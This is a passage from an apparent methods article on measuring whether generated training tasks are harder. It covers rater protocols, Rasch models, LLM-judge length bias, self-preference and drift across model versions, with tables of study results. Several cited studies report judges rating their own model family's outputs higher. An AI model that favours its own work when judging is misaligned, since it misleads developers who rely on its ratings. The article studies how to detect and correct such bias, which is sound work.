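Human and model results can differ even more sharply on single questions. About 96% of students missed one question in the 2022 exam, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, solved it in all five attempts when allowed to reason. Only 38% of students missed one question in the 2019 exam, but GPT-OSS-120B got it wrong in all five attempts with a larger reasoning budget, although it had answered correctly with a smaller one.

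Some of the gap comes from the conditions of the exam. Students had 100 minutes for 30 questions, and the most-missed questions that Park and colleagues list are number 29 or 30, so running out of time may have added to the errors. Guessing also matters, because 203 of the 339 questions originally gave students five options to choose from, while the models had to answer every question without options. Only 9 of the 78 questions in the hardest band were originally multiple-choice.

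### When human difficulty is the wrong standard

The relevant measure of difficulty when choosing tasks to train a model is that model's own solve rate. A question that 96% of students miss is useless for training a model that always gets it right.

The difference is likely to be large where difficulty comes from knowledge instead of reasoning. One PANCE question asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body accumulates copper. The question needs little reasoning, but few candidates may have learned this fact, while a model trained on medical text may recall it at once. In its guide for the PANCE, Claude Opus 5 warns judges not to call such questions easy just because the fact seems elementary to a model. Following that advice improves predictions of human errors but worsens predictions of a solver's.

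The poor results from the course and the medical exams therefore don't prove that judges are equally bad at predicting what models find hard. Testing that requires comparing the judge's ratings with the solve rates of a fixed panel of models. Human error rates remain the right standard when the tasks are meant for people. They are also useful when a paper claims that tasks are harder in general, because agreement between people and unrelated models makes it less likely that the result reflects a quirk of either.

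### A protocol for collecting difficulty ratings

Error rates are expensive to collect, especially for advanced tasks that few people can attempt, so many studies will have to rely on ratings. The following procedure removes the most avoidable problems:

1. Write the question precisely. "Which of these would more second-year students get wrong?" is better than "Which is harder?", because raters may otherwise have different people in mind.
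2. Sample the old and new tasks as for a solver panel, and remove the ones that an audit found broken.
3. Hide the source. Give all the tasks the same layout, and remove labels, comments about difficulty and other signs of where they came from, but leave in every constraint a solver needs.
4. Pair each new task with a randomly chosen old one. Randomize the order of the pairs and which task comes first. Show a judge every pair in both orders.
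5. Have at least three people with relevant knowledge rate each pair independently. Ask them to attempt the tasks before seeing any solution, and record their answers and times.
6. Include some tasks with known human error rates, to check whether the raters can put those in the right order. Repeat a few tasks later on, in case a rater's standards drift.
7. Put the judge through the same procedure, and report its agreement with the raters separately for old and new tasks.

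Asking raters to attempt the tasks before seeing the solutions takes longer, but seeing a solution first can make a problem look obvious. The attempts also provide a small set of human error rates.

The main result is the share of pairs in which raters judged the new task harder. If the two sets are equally difficult, this should be about 50%. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power as before, detecting a true share of 60% takes about 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or roughly 200 pairs, each with different tasks. Extra raters can't replace extra pairs, just as extra attempts by a solver can't replace extra tasks.

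Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree, because raters who guess will sometimes match. Hwang and colleagues' three experts were unanimous on 65.9% of question pairs, but three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25%. When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees, so two experts agreed on average in 0.659 + 0.341/3, or about 77%, of cases. Two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the corrected figure is (0.773 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts therefore find it fairly hard to agree on small differences in difficulty, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them. For ratings on a numerical scale, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way and allows for missing ratings.

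### Separating strict raters from hard tasks

In a pairwise comparison, a rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out because it affects both tasks equally. But with scores from 1 to 5, if a rater who gives high scores happens to see mostly new tasks, they will look harder.

The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the raters' tendencies together with the tasks. It extends the Rasch model, in which success depends on ability minus difficulty, to ratings with several sources of variation. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used it to study people and models rating the quality of news summaries. Their version is

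log [ P(rating = c+1) / P(rating = c) ] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

The left side is the log-odds of a rating of c+1 rather than c. θᵢ is how hard task i appears after accounting for the raters, and ρᵣ is the severity of rater r, which here means reluctance to give high difficulty ratings. The term τ_c is the threshold between ratings c and c+1, and it allows steps on the scale to differ in size. The term δ_d applies only when raters score several properties, such as the amount of reasoning and the knowledge required.

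Differences in rater severity can look like differences in task difficulty. Suppose the four thresholds on a 1-to-5 scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a task has θ = 0.5. The model predicts an average rating of about 3.5 from a rater with severity 0 and about 2.5 from a rater with severity 1. If the first rater scored only new tasks and the second only old ones, the new tasks would appear nearly a full point harder even if the two sets were identical. The model can correct this only if the two raters scored some of the same tasks or are linked through other raters whose tasks overlap with theirs. Without such a link, the model cannot separate the effect of a strict rater from that of an easy set of tasks.

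After fitting the model, the analyst should look at the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the model predicts. Two standard statistics, infit and outfit, summarize the residuals for each rater. Values near 1 are normal, and much higher values indicate erratic rating. Cong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the raters that these statistics flagged, and their main findings held.

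The choice of raters can matter more than the statistics. Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 between quality estimates from eight people and those from 17 small open models. Leaving out the smallest models raised it only to 0.41. Also leaving out the five crowd workers, so that only the three experts remained, raised it to 0.69.

The model assumes that each rater is equally strict with every task, but the LeetCode results suggest that a judge may not be. To check, an analyst can estimate task difficulty from the human ratings alone, use those estimates to predict the judge's ratings, and average the judge's residuals separately for old and new tasks. If the judge rates old tasks on average 0.4 points lower than predicted and new tasks 0.4 points higher, then 0.8 points of any rise in its ratings from old to new tasks come from how it treats the two sources, not from a difference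 that the human raters saw.

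## Testing judges for length bias and self-preference

Some of the rise in a judge's ratings can come from the judge's own biases, and two are a particular risk for automated curricula. Length bias is a tendency to rate longer text higher when the substance is the same. Self-preference is a tendency to rate text from the judge's own model family higher than its quality warrants.

### How each bias can imitate progress

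Rewriting usually makes prompts longer. Four rounds of Evol-Instruct, for example, can add up to 80 words. If a judge raised its difficulty rating by half a point for every 20 extra words (an invented figure), 80 extra words would raise the rating by 2 points even if the task became no harder. The rise would also look like steady progress, because the prompts grow in every round.

Self-preference matters because developers often use the same model, or two related ones, to write and rate the tasks. The old tasks usually come from people or another model, so self-preference can raise only the new tasks' ratings. This makes it hard to interpret the higher difficulty labels GPT-4o gave its own LeetCode problems.

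Most research on these biases concerns answers, not tasks. A judge may rate a long answer as more thorough than a short one without rating a long question as harder. Minami and colleagues suggested that long descriptions had misled their judge, but they relied on research about answers and did not test the idea. The effect of self-preference on difficulty ratings is even less certain. A judge might rate tasks written by its own model family as better made but also as easier, because the wording is familiar. That would exaggerate any improvement in quality and hide a real rise in difficulty. Developers therefore need to test their own judge on their own tasks and cannot rely on a correction from the studies below.

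### Padding a task

The most direct test changes only a task's length. The tester adds text to a sample of old tasks without changing the problems, then has the judge rate both versions. *BabelJudge* (2026), a set of tests for judges, instead lengthens answers by appending repeated sentences, which makes the longer answer strictly worse.

Tasks can be padded more naturally. "A train travels 180 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" could become "A passenger train leaves the station in the morning and follows its usual route. It covers a distance of 180 km, and the whole journey takes 2 hours. What is the train's average speed over this journey?" The second version is nearly three times as long but requires the same division. Adding irrelevant numbers would make the task harder, because a solver would have to work out that they don't matter.

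Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similar test on answers. Five judges compared 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. An unbiased judge should have declared each pair a tie. Soumik also compared answers that used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, with plain prose with the same content. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

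| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score is at most about 0.14. Llama and Gemini Pro therefore clearly preferred longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be chance unless it declared ties in at least four-fifths of the pairs. These are all older models, so current judges may behave differently, but the variation is a reason not to assume that every judge has a length bias or that the bias is always the same size.

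Four of the five judges preferred formatting more strongly than length. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatted pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Generated tasks often have headings and lists that human-written tasks lack, so both sets need the same layout.

A judge that gives every task the same rating would pass a padding test, so the test needs a control. Soumik included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, and all five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of them. For tasks, the control could be a version that needs an extra step, such as finding the train's average speed over two legs of different lengths and speeds. A usable judge should rate the padded version as hard as the original and the version with the extra step harder.

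Testers should compare the original and padded versions separately with the same third task. A judge shown both versions side by side may detect that they are the same problem and declare a tie, even though it would rate the longer one higher if shown them separately. Suppose the judge rates the original harder than the third task in 50% of comparisons and the padded version harder in 56%. If padding changes the judge's choice for a fifth of the tasks, a sample of 400 tasks gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, enough to distinguish this 6-point effect from zero.

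### Shortening a task and matching lengths

Padding written by a tester may differ from the extra text a generator adds, which might include jargon, a fictional setting or instructions about tone. Shortening the new tasks tests the effect of the generator's own text. An editor removes everything a solver doesn't need and keeps every condition, and a second person checks that the reference answer still holds. If the judge's ratings fall but the fixed solver panel's solve rates don't change, the removed text was raising the ratings without making the tasks harder.

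Shortening tasks is slower than padding them because it can't be done mechanically. Cutting off the end of a task usually removes a condition or the question itself. If two editors disagree about whether a sentence is necessary, the task may be ambiguous and should be included in the audit for broken tasks.

The easiest test compares only old and new tasks of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that matches the lengths of the answers a judge compares. Matching needs no editing, but it can leave an unrepresentative sample. Suppose old tasks average 60 words with a standard deviation of 20, and new ones average 110 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve, only about 11% of the old tasks have more than 85 words and about 20% of the new ones have fewer. Most close matches would come from the longest old tasks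 and the shortest new ones, and results for those could differ from results for the whole curriculum.

### Adjusting for length and family in a regression

A regression can use all the comparisons instead of only the matched ones. This method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate if the answers were equally long.

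The adjustment made win rates much less sensitive to length. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50%. Its win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. The adjustment changed these figures to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation across models with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

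To apply the method to a curriculum, a judge compares pairs of tasks, A and B, and says which is harder. The model is

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = β_S (S_A − S_B) + β_L × log₂(words in A / words in B) + β_F (F_A − F_B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the judge chooses A or B. S is 1 for a new task and 0 for an old one. F is 1 if the task's author belongs to the judge's model family and 0 otherwise. β_L is the effect of doubling a task's length, and β_S is the judge's preference for new tasks when length and family are equal. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the analyst can add a term for order.

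Suppose people wrote the old tasks and the new tasks are twice as long. In this invented example, the regression gives β_S = 0.10, β_L = 0.70 and β_F = 0.30.

| Judge | Length of new task | Log-odds of choosing it | How often the judge chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's family | Twice the old one | 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 75% |
| Unrelated family | Twice the old one | 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 | 69% |
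| Generator's family | Same as the old one | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 60% |
| Unrelated family | Same as the old one | 0.10 | 52.5% |

A developer who used only a judge from the generator's family would report that new tasks were harder in 75% of comparisons. After adjusting for the effects of length and shared family, the figure is 52.5%, only 2.5 points above an even split. If the standard error of β_S is 0.08, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 56%. Because this interval includes 50%, the result is consistent with no difference in judged difficulty.

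The regression works only if the data can separate the three effects. If every judge belongs to the generator's family, S and F are always equal in this example, so no analysis can separate their effects. Length causes the same problem if every new task is exactly twice as long as its partner. Adding pairs of two old tasks or two new tasks helps, because length varies within those pairs while source doesn't. The standard errors need to be clustered by pair, or by seed if one seed produced several tasks.

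Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a similar regression on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, but also controlled for the amount of unique content in each answer. Two of the four judges, Gemma and Qwen, still strongly favored longer answers, while human researchers showed no significant preference for length. Hou and colleagues also added a sentence to the judge's prompt to counter length bias, but at least 97% of decisions stayed the same. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a judge to ignore length will solve the problem.

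### When length is part of the difficulty

Controlling for length can also remove a real increase in difficulty, because harder tasks often need more words. In the math problems that Cabrera and colleagues studied, doubling a problem's length was associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher (95% interval about 3 to 13), in a regression that allowed for differences between the five models. All the problems fit comfortably within the models' input limits, so exceeding those limits did not cause the failures.

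Cabrera and colleagues don't claim that length caused the failures. The longer problems may have needed more reasoning, or the extra text may have distracted the models. Either way, a judge that rated the longer problems harder would often have been right, and a length-adjusted comparison would wrongly treat that part of its judgment as bias. The same issue arises when judges compare answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research that attributes longer answers' higher win rates mainly to the extra information they contain.

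The padding test helps because it changes the number of words without changing what the task requires. Running the fixed solver panel on the padded tasks as well gives four possible results:

| Judge's rating after padding | Panel's solve rate after padding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | The judge has a length bias |
| Rises | Falls | Extra words make the tasks harder for these solvers, and the judge may be detecting this |
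| No change | No change | There is no sign of length bias, so the judge probably rates longer new tasks higher because of something else in them |
| No change | Falls | The judge misses a real source of failure |

The padding result can also replace the length coefficient in the adjustment. In the invented example, β_L was 0.70, but this could include the effect of harder conditions in longer tasks as well as length bias. Suppose padding a task to twice its length leaves solve rates unchanged but raises the judge's rate of choosing it from 50% to 56%, an increase of 0.24 in log-odds. The analyst should then subtract 0.24 for length bias instead of 0.70. For an unrelated judge, this lowers the log-odds of choosing the new task from 0.80 to 0.56, which is a rate of about 64%. If padding instead raises the judge's rate to 66%, the correction is 0.66 in log-odds, and the adjusted rate for the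 new task is about 53%.

The first result would support a claim that the new tasks look harder for reasons other than length, and the second would suggest that length explains most of the apparent increase in difficulty. Researchers who can't run the padding test should report both the unadjusted and the length-adjusted figures, since length bias can make the unadjusted figure too high, and the adjusted figure can be too low if harder tasks are also longer.

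### Early evidence of self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an influential early study of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by people and the other models, and tended to favor their own. GPT-4 also recognized its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better or worse, models that recognized their text better also favored it more.

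These comparisons left open two other explanations for why a model chooses its own text. The text may really be better, in which case a strong model would look biased for being right. A judge may also make more mistakes on difficult items, some of which favor its own text. In this study, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Averaging over both orders reduces this inconsistency but does not make the judges accurate.

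### Judge errors on hard items

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, developed a test that separates self-preference from a general inability to judge. They call it an evaluator quality baseline:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Measure how often the judge votes for its own worse answer.
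3. Replace that answer with another model's worse answer to the same question, and measure how often the judge votes for the replacement.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

A judge that failed a math problem may not be able to tell which of two solutions is correct. It will then vote for some wrong answers no matter which model wrote them, so only the extra votes for its own wrong answers count as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied this distinction to 37,448 evaluations, reproducing the methods of four earlier studies. The rows below show some of their results.

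| Judge | Test | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from votes for others' worse answers (points) | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math problems | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math problems | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

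The two GPT-4 rows repeat the kind of comparison that Panickssery and colleagues made. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries about half the time, but it voted for other models' worse summaries even more often, so the first rate does not by itself show self-preference. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so these rows depend on its judgment. The math results don't have this weakness because the problems have known answers.

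Roytburg and colleagues report that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. For example, a judge that chose at random would vote for wrong answers half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, so the baseline would account for all of its apparent bias. However, about half of the experiments still showed statistically significant self-preference after the correction, and it was more common among the larger models.

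The tester can use a similar baseline for difficulty ratings. They pair tasks from the judge's model family with tasks from other generators that the panel solves at about the same rate, then check whether the judge rates the two groups differently. If the judge misrates both groups equally, the problem is accuracy rather than self-preference.

### Comparing judges on the same text

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' preference for a model family rather than for their own text, since no judge rated an answer it had written. Each of four families of open models judged all six pairings of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

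To measure judges' bias toward their own families, Awuni and colleagues compared how strongly different judges supported the same family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix bias with quality, because a judge should support a family that writes better answers. In the table, support is the average share of a comparison that a family won, with a tie counting as half.

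| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for this family | Lift from its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the other families makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased (0.620 against 0.460) and the Yi judge look fair (0.497 against 0.501), because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Measured against the other judges, the average self-preference over the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

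Quality differences probably don't explain the family effect, because each lift compares judgments of the same answers. The effect also remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences on a subset of the pairs. Familiar wording may explain much of it. Answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. That reduction doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the effect, since the same qualities might make an answer both predictable and good.

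Judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random errors alone can't produce rates this high. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 50%. A higher rate means that the order affects the judge's choices, so a study should report the reversal rate for each judge.

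Self-preference can also be negative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with others that two separate judges had scored as about equal. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the others and three showed almost no preference. However, the study's baseline was how often a judge consistently chose one of two other models' answers, which doesn't correct for a popular style that the judge also uses. Comparing several judges on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, would help.

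### Labels and hidden sources

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 of 200 prewritten story elements. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly.

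Chae, Kim and colleagues found a self-preference of only 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. This estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same ratings. Including them raised the estimate to 0.18, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed self-preference to differ between judges.

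In a second experiment, the judges saw selections labeled either as their own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. In a further test on research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty but lowered those for feasibility, so its effect on difficulty ratings is hard to predict.

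The lack of self-preference in the blind test is consistent with the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found, because the story elements had fixed wording, while the answers in the family study kept each model's own style. Generated tasks are more like those answers, so their wording may reveal their source even without a label. Hiding the source is still necessary to remove label effects.

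Neither SSLogic nor Code2Math was large enough to show whether generators write tasks that suit their own family, but a translation study provides some evidence. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts, translate them and rank the translations. When an independent metric scored the translations, each model ranked an average of 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places. Most of the texts were in languages with little training data, where models repeat themselves more, so the effect may be smaller for English tasks. *Silencer* (2025) also distinguishes the bias of models that write test questions from the bias of judges.

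If solvers from the generator's family find its tasks easier than other solvers do, a judge from that family that rates the tasks as easy may be accurate for those solvers but underestimate the difficulty for others. Comparing the judge's ratings with each solver's results would show which solvers the ratings fit.

### A crossed judge design

A study can address these problems together by having judges from several families rate tasks from several sources:

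1. Use at least four judges from different families, including some unrelated to any generator. Leave out any judge that helped filter the tasks or whose ratings served as a training reward.
2. Include human-written tasks and, if possible, tasks from at least two generators in different families.
3. Hide the sources as for human raters, and also remove round numbers and leftover phrases from the rewriting prompt.
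4. Have every judge compare the same pairs in both orders, and report how often each judge reverses its choice.
5. Give every judge the padding test and its control.
6. For each source, compare the judge from its own family with the other judges.

The invented results below show the share of comparisons in which each judge rated a source's task as harder. Families A and B each supplied a generator and a judge, while C and D supplied only judges.

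| Judge | Tasks from A | Tasks from B | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 48% | 36% |
| B | 58% | 56% | 36% |
| C | 58% | 48% | 44% |
| D | 58% | 48% | 44% |

A's tasks won 66% of their comparisons under judge A, which is from the same family, and 58% under each of the other judges, a lift of 8 points. B's tasks got the same lift from judge B. Because one task has to win each comparison, a judge that favors its own family's tasks also lowers the win rates of the other tasks. Judge A alone would put A's tasks 30 points ahead of the human-written ones, while the unrelated judges, C and D, put them only 14 points ahead.

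Evaluators should then apply the length adjustment to that 14-point gap, because unrelated judges can share a length bias. The margin of error also depends on the number of tasks. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the margin on each family's lift was about 2.7 points with 194 prompts. With 50 prompts, it would be about 5.3 points, so a lift of 5 points could easily be chance.

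## Detecting changes in judges and raters over time

Developers often have a judge rate each round of tasks as soon as the generator writes it. If the rounds are weeks apart, the provider may update the judge between them, or someone may edit the rating prompt. A change in the average rating could then come from the tasks, the judging, or both, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

Suppose an old version of a judge rates round 1 and a new version rates round 4. The table below, which uses invented numbers, also includes two ratings that developers seldom collect: the old version's rating of round 4 and the new version's rating of round 1.

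| Judge | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| New version | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The developers would report a rise from 5.0 to 5.6. But each version's own ratings rise by only 0.1, so the other 0.5 comes from the update.

### Drift in human raters

Human raters can drift even within a single session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, studied an exam in which examiners score medical students on clinical tasks from 6 to 27. Some examiners also scored filmed performances between live candidates, and each film's position in the session varied. Adjusted for differences between examiners, the films' scores averaged 19.9 when they came early in the session and 18.6 when they came late.

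The scores from the exam as a whole, most of them for live candidates, showed no such trend. Because live candidates differ, a change in their scores can come from either the students or the examiners. The films stayed the same, so a change in their scores could show that the examiners had changed.

The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues describe one earlier exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station, or 8.8% over ten stations, and another in which they fell slightly. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) divided the scoring of an essay exam into five periods and found that raters moved towards the average severity. Drift can be too small to matter. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Inc.) reports a total effect of less than one point on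 tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

### What an update can do to a judge

A model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, but its provider can replace it with a newer one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) is a preregistered study that measured the effect of such replacements. An older and a newer model from each of three families scored the same research proposals, which came from machine-learning conference submissions. The prompt and each model's weights were fixed. The judges rated the quality of proposals, not the difficulty of tasks, but an update could affect difficulty ratings in the same ways.

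The table gives results for 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral. Changes in the average are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two versions rank the proposals identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Update | Change in average score | Rank agreement | Share of top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 SD | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
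| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 SD | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 SD | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The main change in Qwen was a shift in scale, with the new version giving higher average scores to weak, middling and strong proposals alike. A shift of 0.33 SD is large for a curriculum study. In an earlier example, a real 0.5 SD increase in difficulty raised an unchanged judge's ratings by only 0.2 SD. When only the scale has shifted, Zhang and Yang recommend calibration, which uses items that both versions have scored to convert old scores to the new scale.

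With Gemma, the new version ranked the proposals in a different order. The average score barely changed, and the 95% interval for the change includes zero, but the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 SD lower and strong ones 0.43 SD higher. Two proposals with the same old score could receive different new ones, so no formula can convert the old scores into the new order. The remedy is to rescore everything with the new version or keep using the old one.

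The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores stopped distinguishing between them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped to separate sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same update didn't cause this problem on code-review tasks. Zhang and Yang advise against using a new version that fails this way. If developers used such a judge to rate a curriculum, the tasks would appear equally difficult in every round, even if they were becoming much harder.

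The 59% change in Mistral's top selection is less informative than the 93% figure, because when nearly all scores are equal, the rule for breaking ties decides most of the selection. A later calculation in the same paper puts the change at about 34%, less than the 38% that changed when the old version scored the proposals twice. For Gemma, the later calculation gives a change of about 52%, compared with 24% when the old version repeated its own scoring and 11% when the new version did. Most of Gemma's change therefore came from the update.

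Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 scorings on fixed items before a new version goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the scores fall on one value, or do the scores barely separate sound items from flawed ones? If so, don't use the new version.
2. Do the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself when it repeats the scoring? If so, rescore everything or keep the old version.
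3. Do more than 10% of decisions at the pass mark change? If so, calibrate.

Even a change between the two Qwen versions would require rescoring under the second question. Their rank agreement with each other was 0.61, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 when each version repeated its own scoring. Updates that shift scores without changing the ranking may therefore be uncommon.

Newer judges are not always stricter. GPT-5.5 gave the same proposals scores 0.73 SD lower than GPT-5.4 did, but the newer Qwen gave them higher scores than its predecessor did.

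*LLM Judges as Raters*, the preregistered audit of essay judges from August 2026, also reports a shift in severity for all five version changes it tested. Scores for the same Brazilian exam essays changed by between -133 and +125 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The largest fall was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The two versions' scores correlated almost equally well with human scores (0.51 and 0.53), so a developer who checked only that correlation would have missed the change.

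### Rescoring all the rounds together

The simplest remedy is to keep the tasks from every round and rate them all again at the end of the study:

1. Draw a random sample from each round, after applying the same filters.
2. Remove round numbers, dates and any other signs of when the generator wrote a task.
3. Shuffle the tasks from all rounds together.
4. Have one judge rate them all, with the same version, prompt and settings throughout. Use a separate conversation for each task so that one task can't influence the rating of the next.
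5. Compare the rounds using only these new ratings.

The easiest judge to keep at one version is an open-weight model that the developers run themselves. A dated version of a hosted model is less certain to stay the same, because the provider can still change the software that runs it. If that happens partway through the judging, shuffling spreads the effect across all the rounds, as it does with a solver panel.

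Rescoring with a language model is usually cheap. The essay audit used 110,571 calls and cost about $460. At that price, scoring 400 tasks from each of five rounds, three times per task, would cost about $25, although long tasks would cost more.

Each human rater also needs to receive tasks from every round in random order, so that fatigue and changes in standards affect all rounds about equally.

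Joint rescoring makes the rounds comparable, but the ratings can still be wrong. A judge with a length bias has that bias in every round, so the tests for length bias and self-preference are still necessary. Developers should also check the spread of the ratings, in case the judge has collapsed as Mistral did. Repeating the rescoring with a second judge shows whether the size of the rise depends on the judge.

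### When a study still needs anchors

Some studies can't rely on rescoring tasks at the end. If a curriculum uses ratings to filter tasks or reward the generator, a change in the judge affects training immediately, and rescoring later can't undo that. Repeating human ratings may cost too much, or the original raters may have left. The old tasks may also be unavailable if a published paper includes only their ratings.

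Judges can also become unavailable. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A team that still has its tasks can rescore them with another judge, but it can't extend the old judge's series of ratings.

In these cases, developers need anchor items, which stay unchanged and which the judge or raters score again at intervals. Exam boards already do this. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment) describes mixing responses that experts have already scored into the raters' normal work. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examines whether shared benchmark essays would make drift easier to detect. Shared items also link raters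 and periods, as a many-facet Rasch model requires.

If the old and new versions score the same anchors, the number required for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × s² / d²

where d is the smallest shift worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the changes in individual anchors' scores. With s = 1 point and d = 0.3 points, n is about 87. In the essay audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts with at least 86% power. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100.

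Choosing anchors by their old ratings can make raters seem to drift when they haven't. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a second score of 1 or 2 is equally likely regardless of the first score. If 90 of 100 selected papers first scored 2 and the other ten scored 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on rescoring, although the raters' standards have not changed. Real scores are less random, but a task with an unusually high rating will still tend to get a lower one next time. Choosing anchors at random avoids this. If the sample must include particular score levels, the analyst can compare the later scores with a second set of scores from the original period.

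### The method in "Who Drifted"

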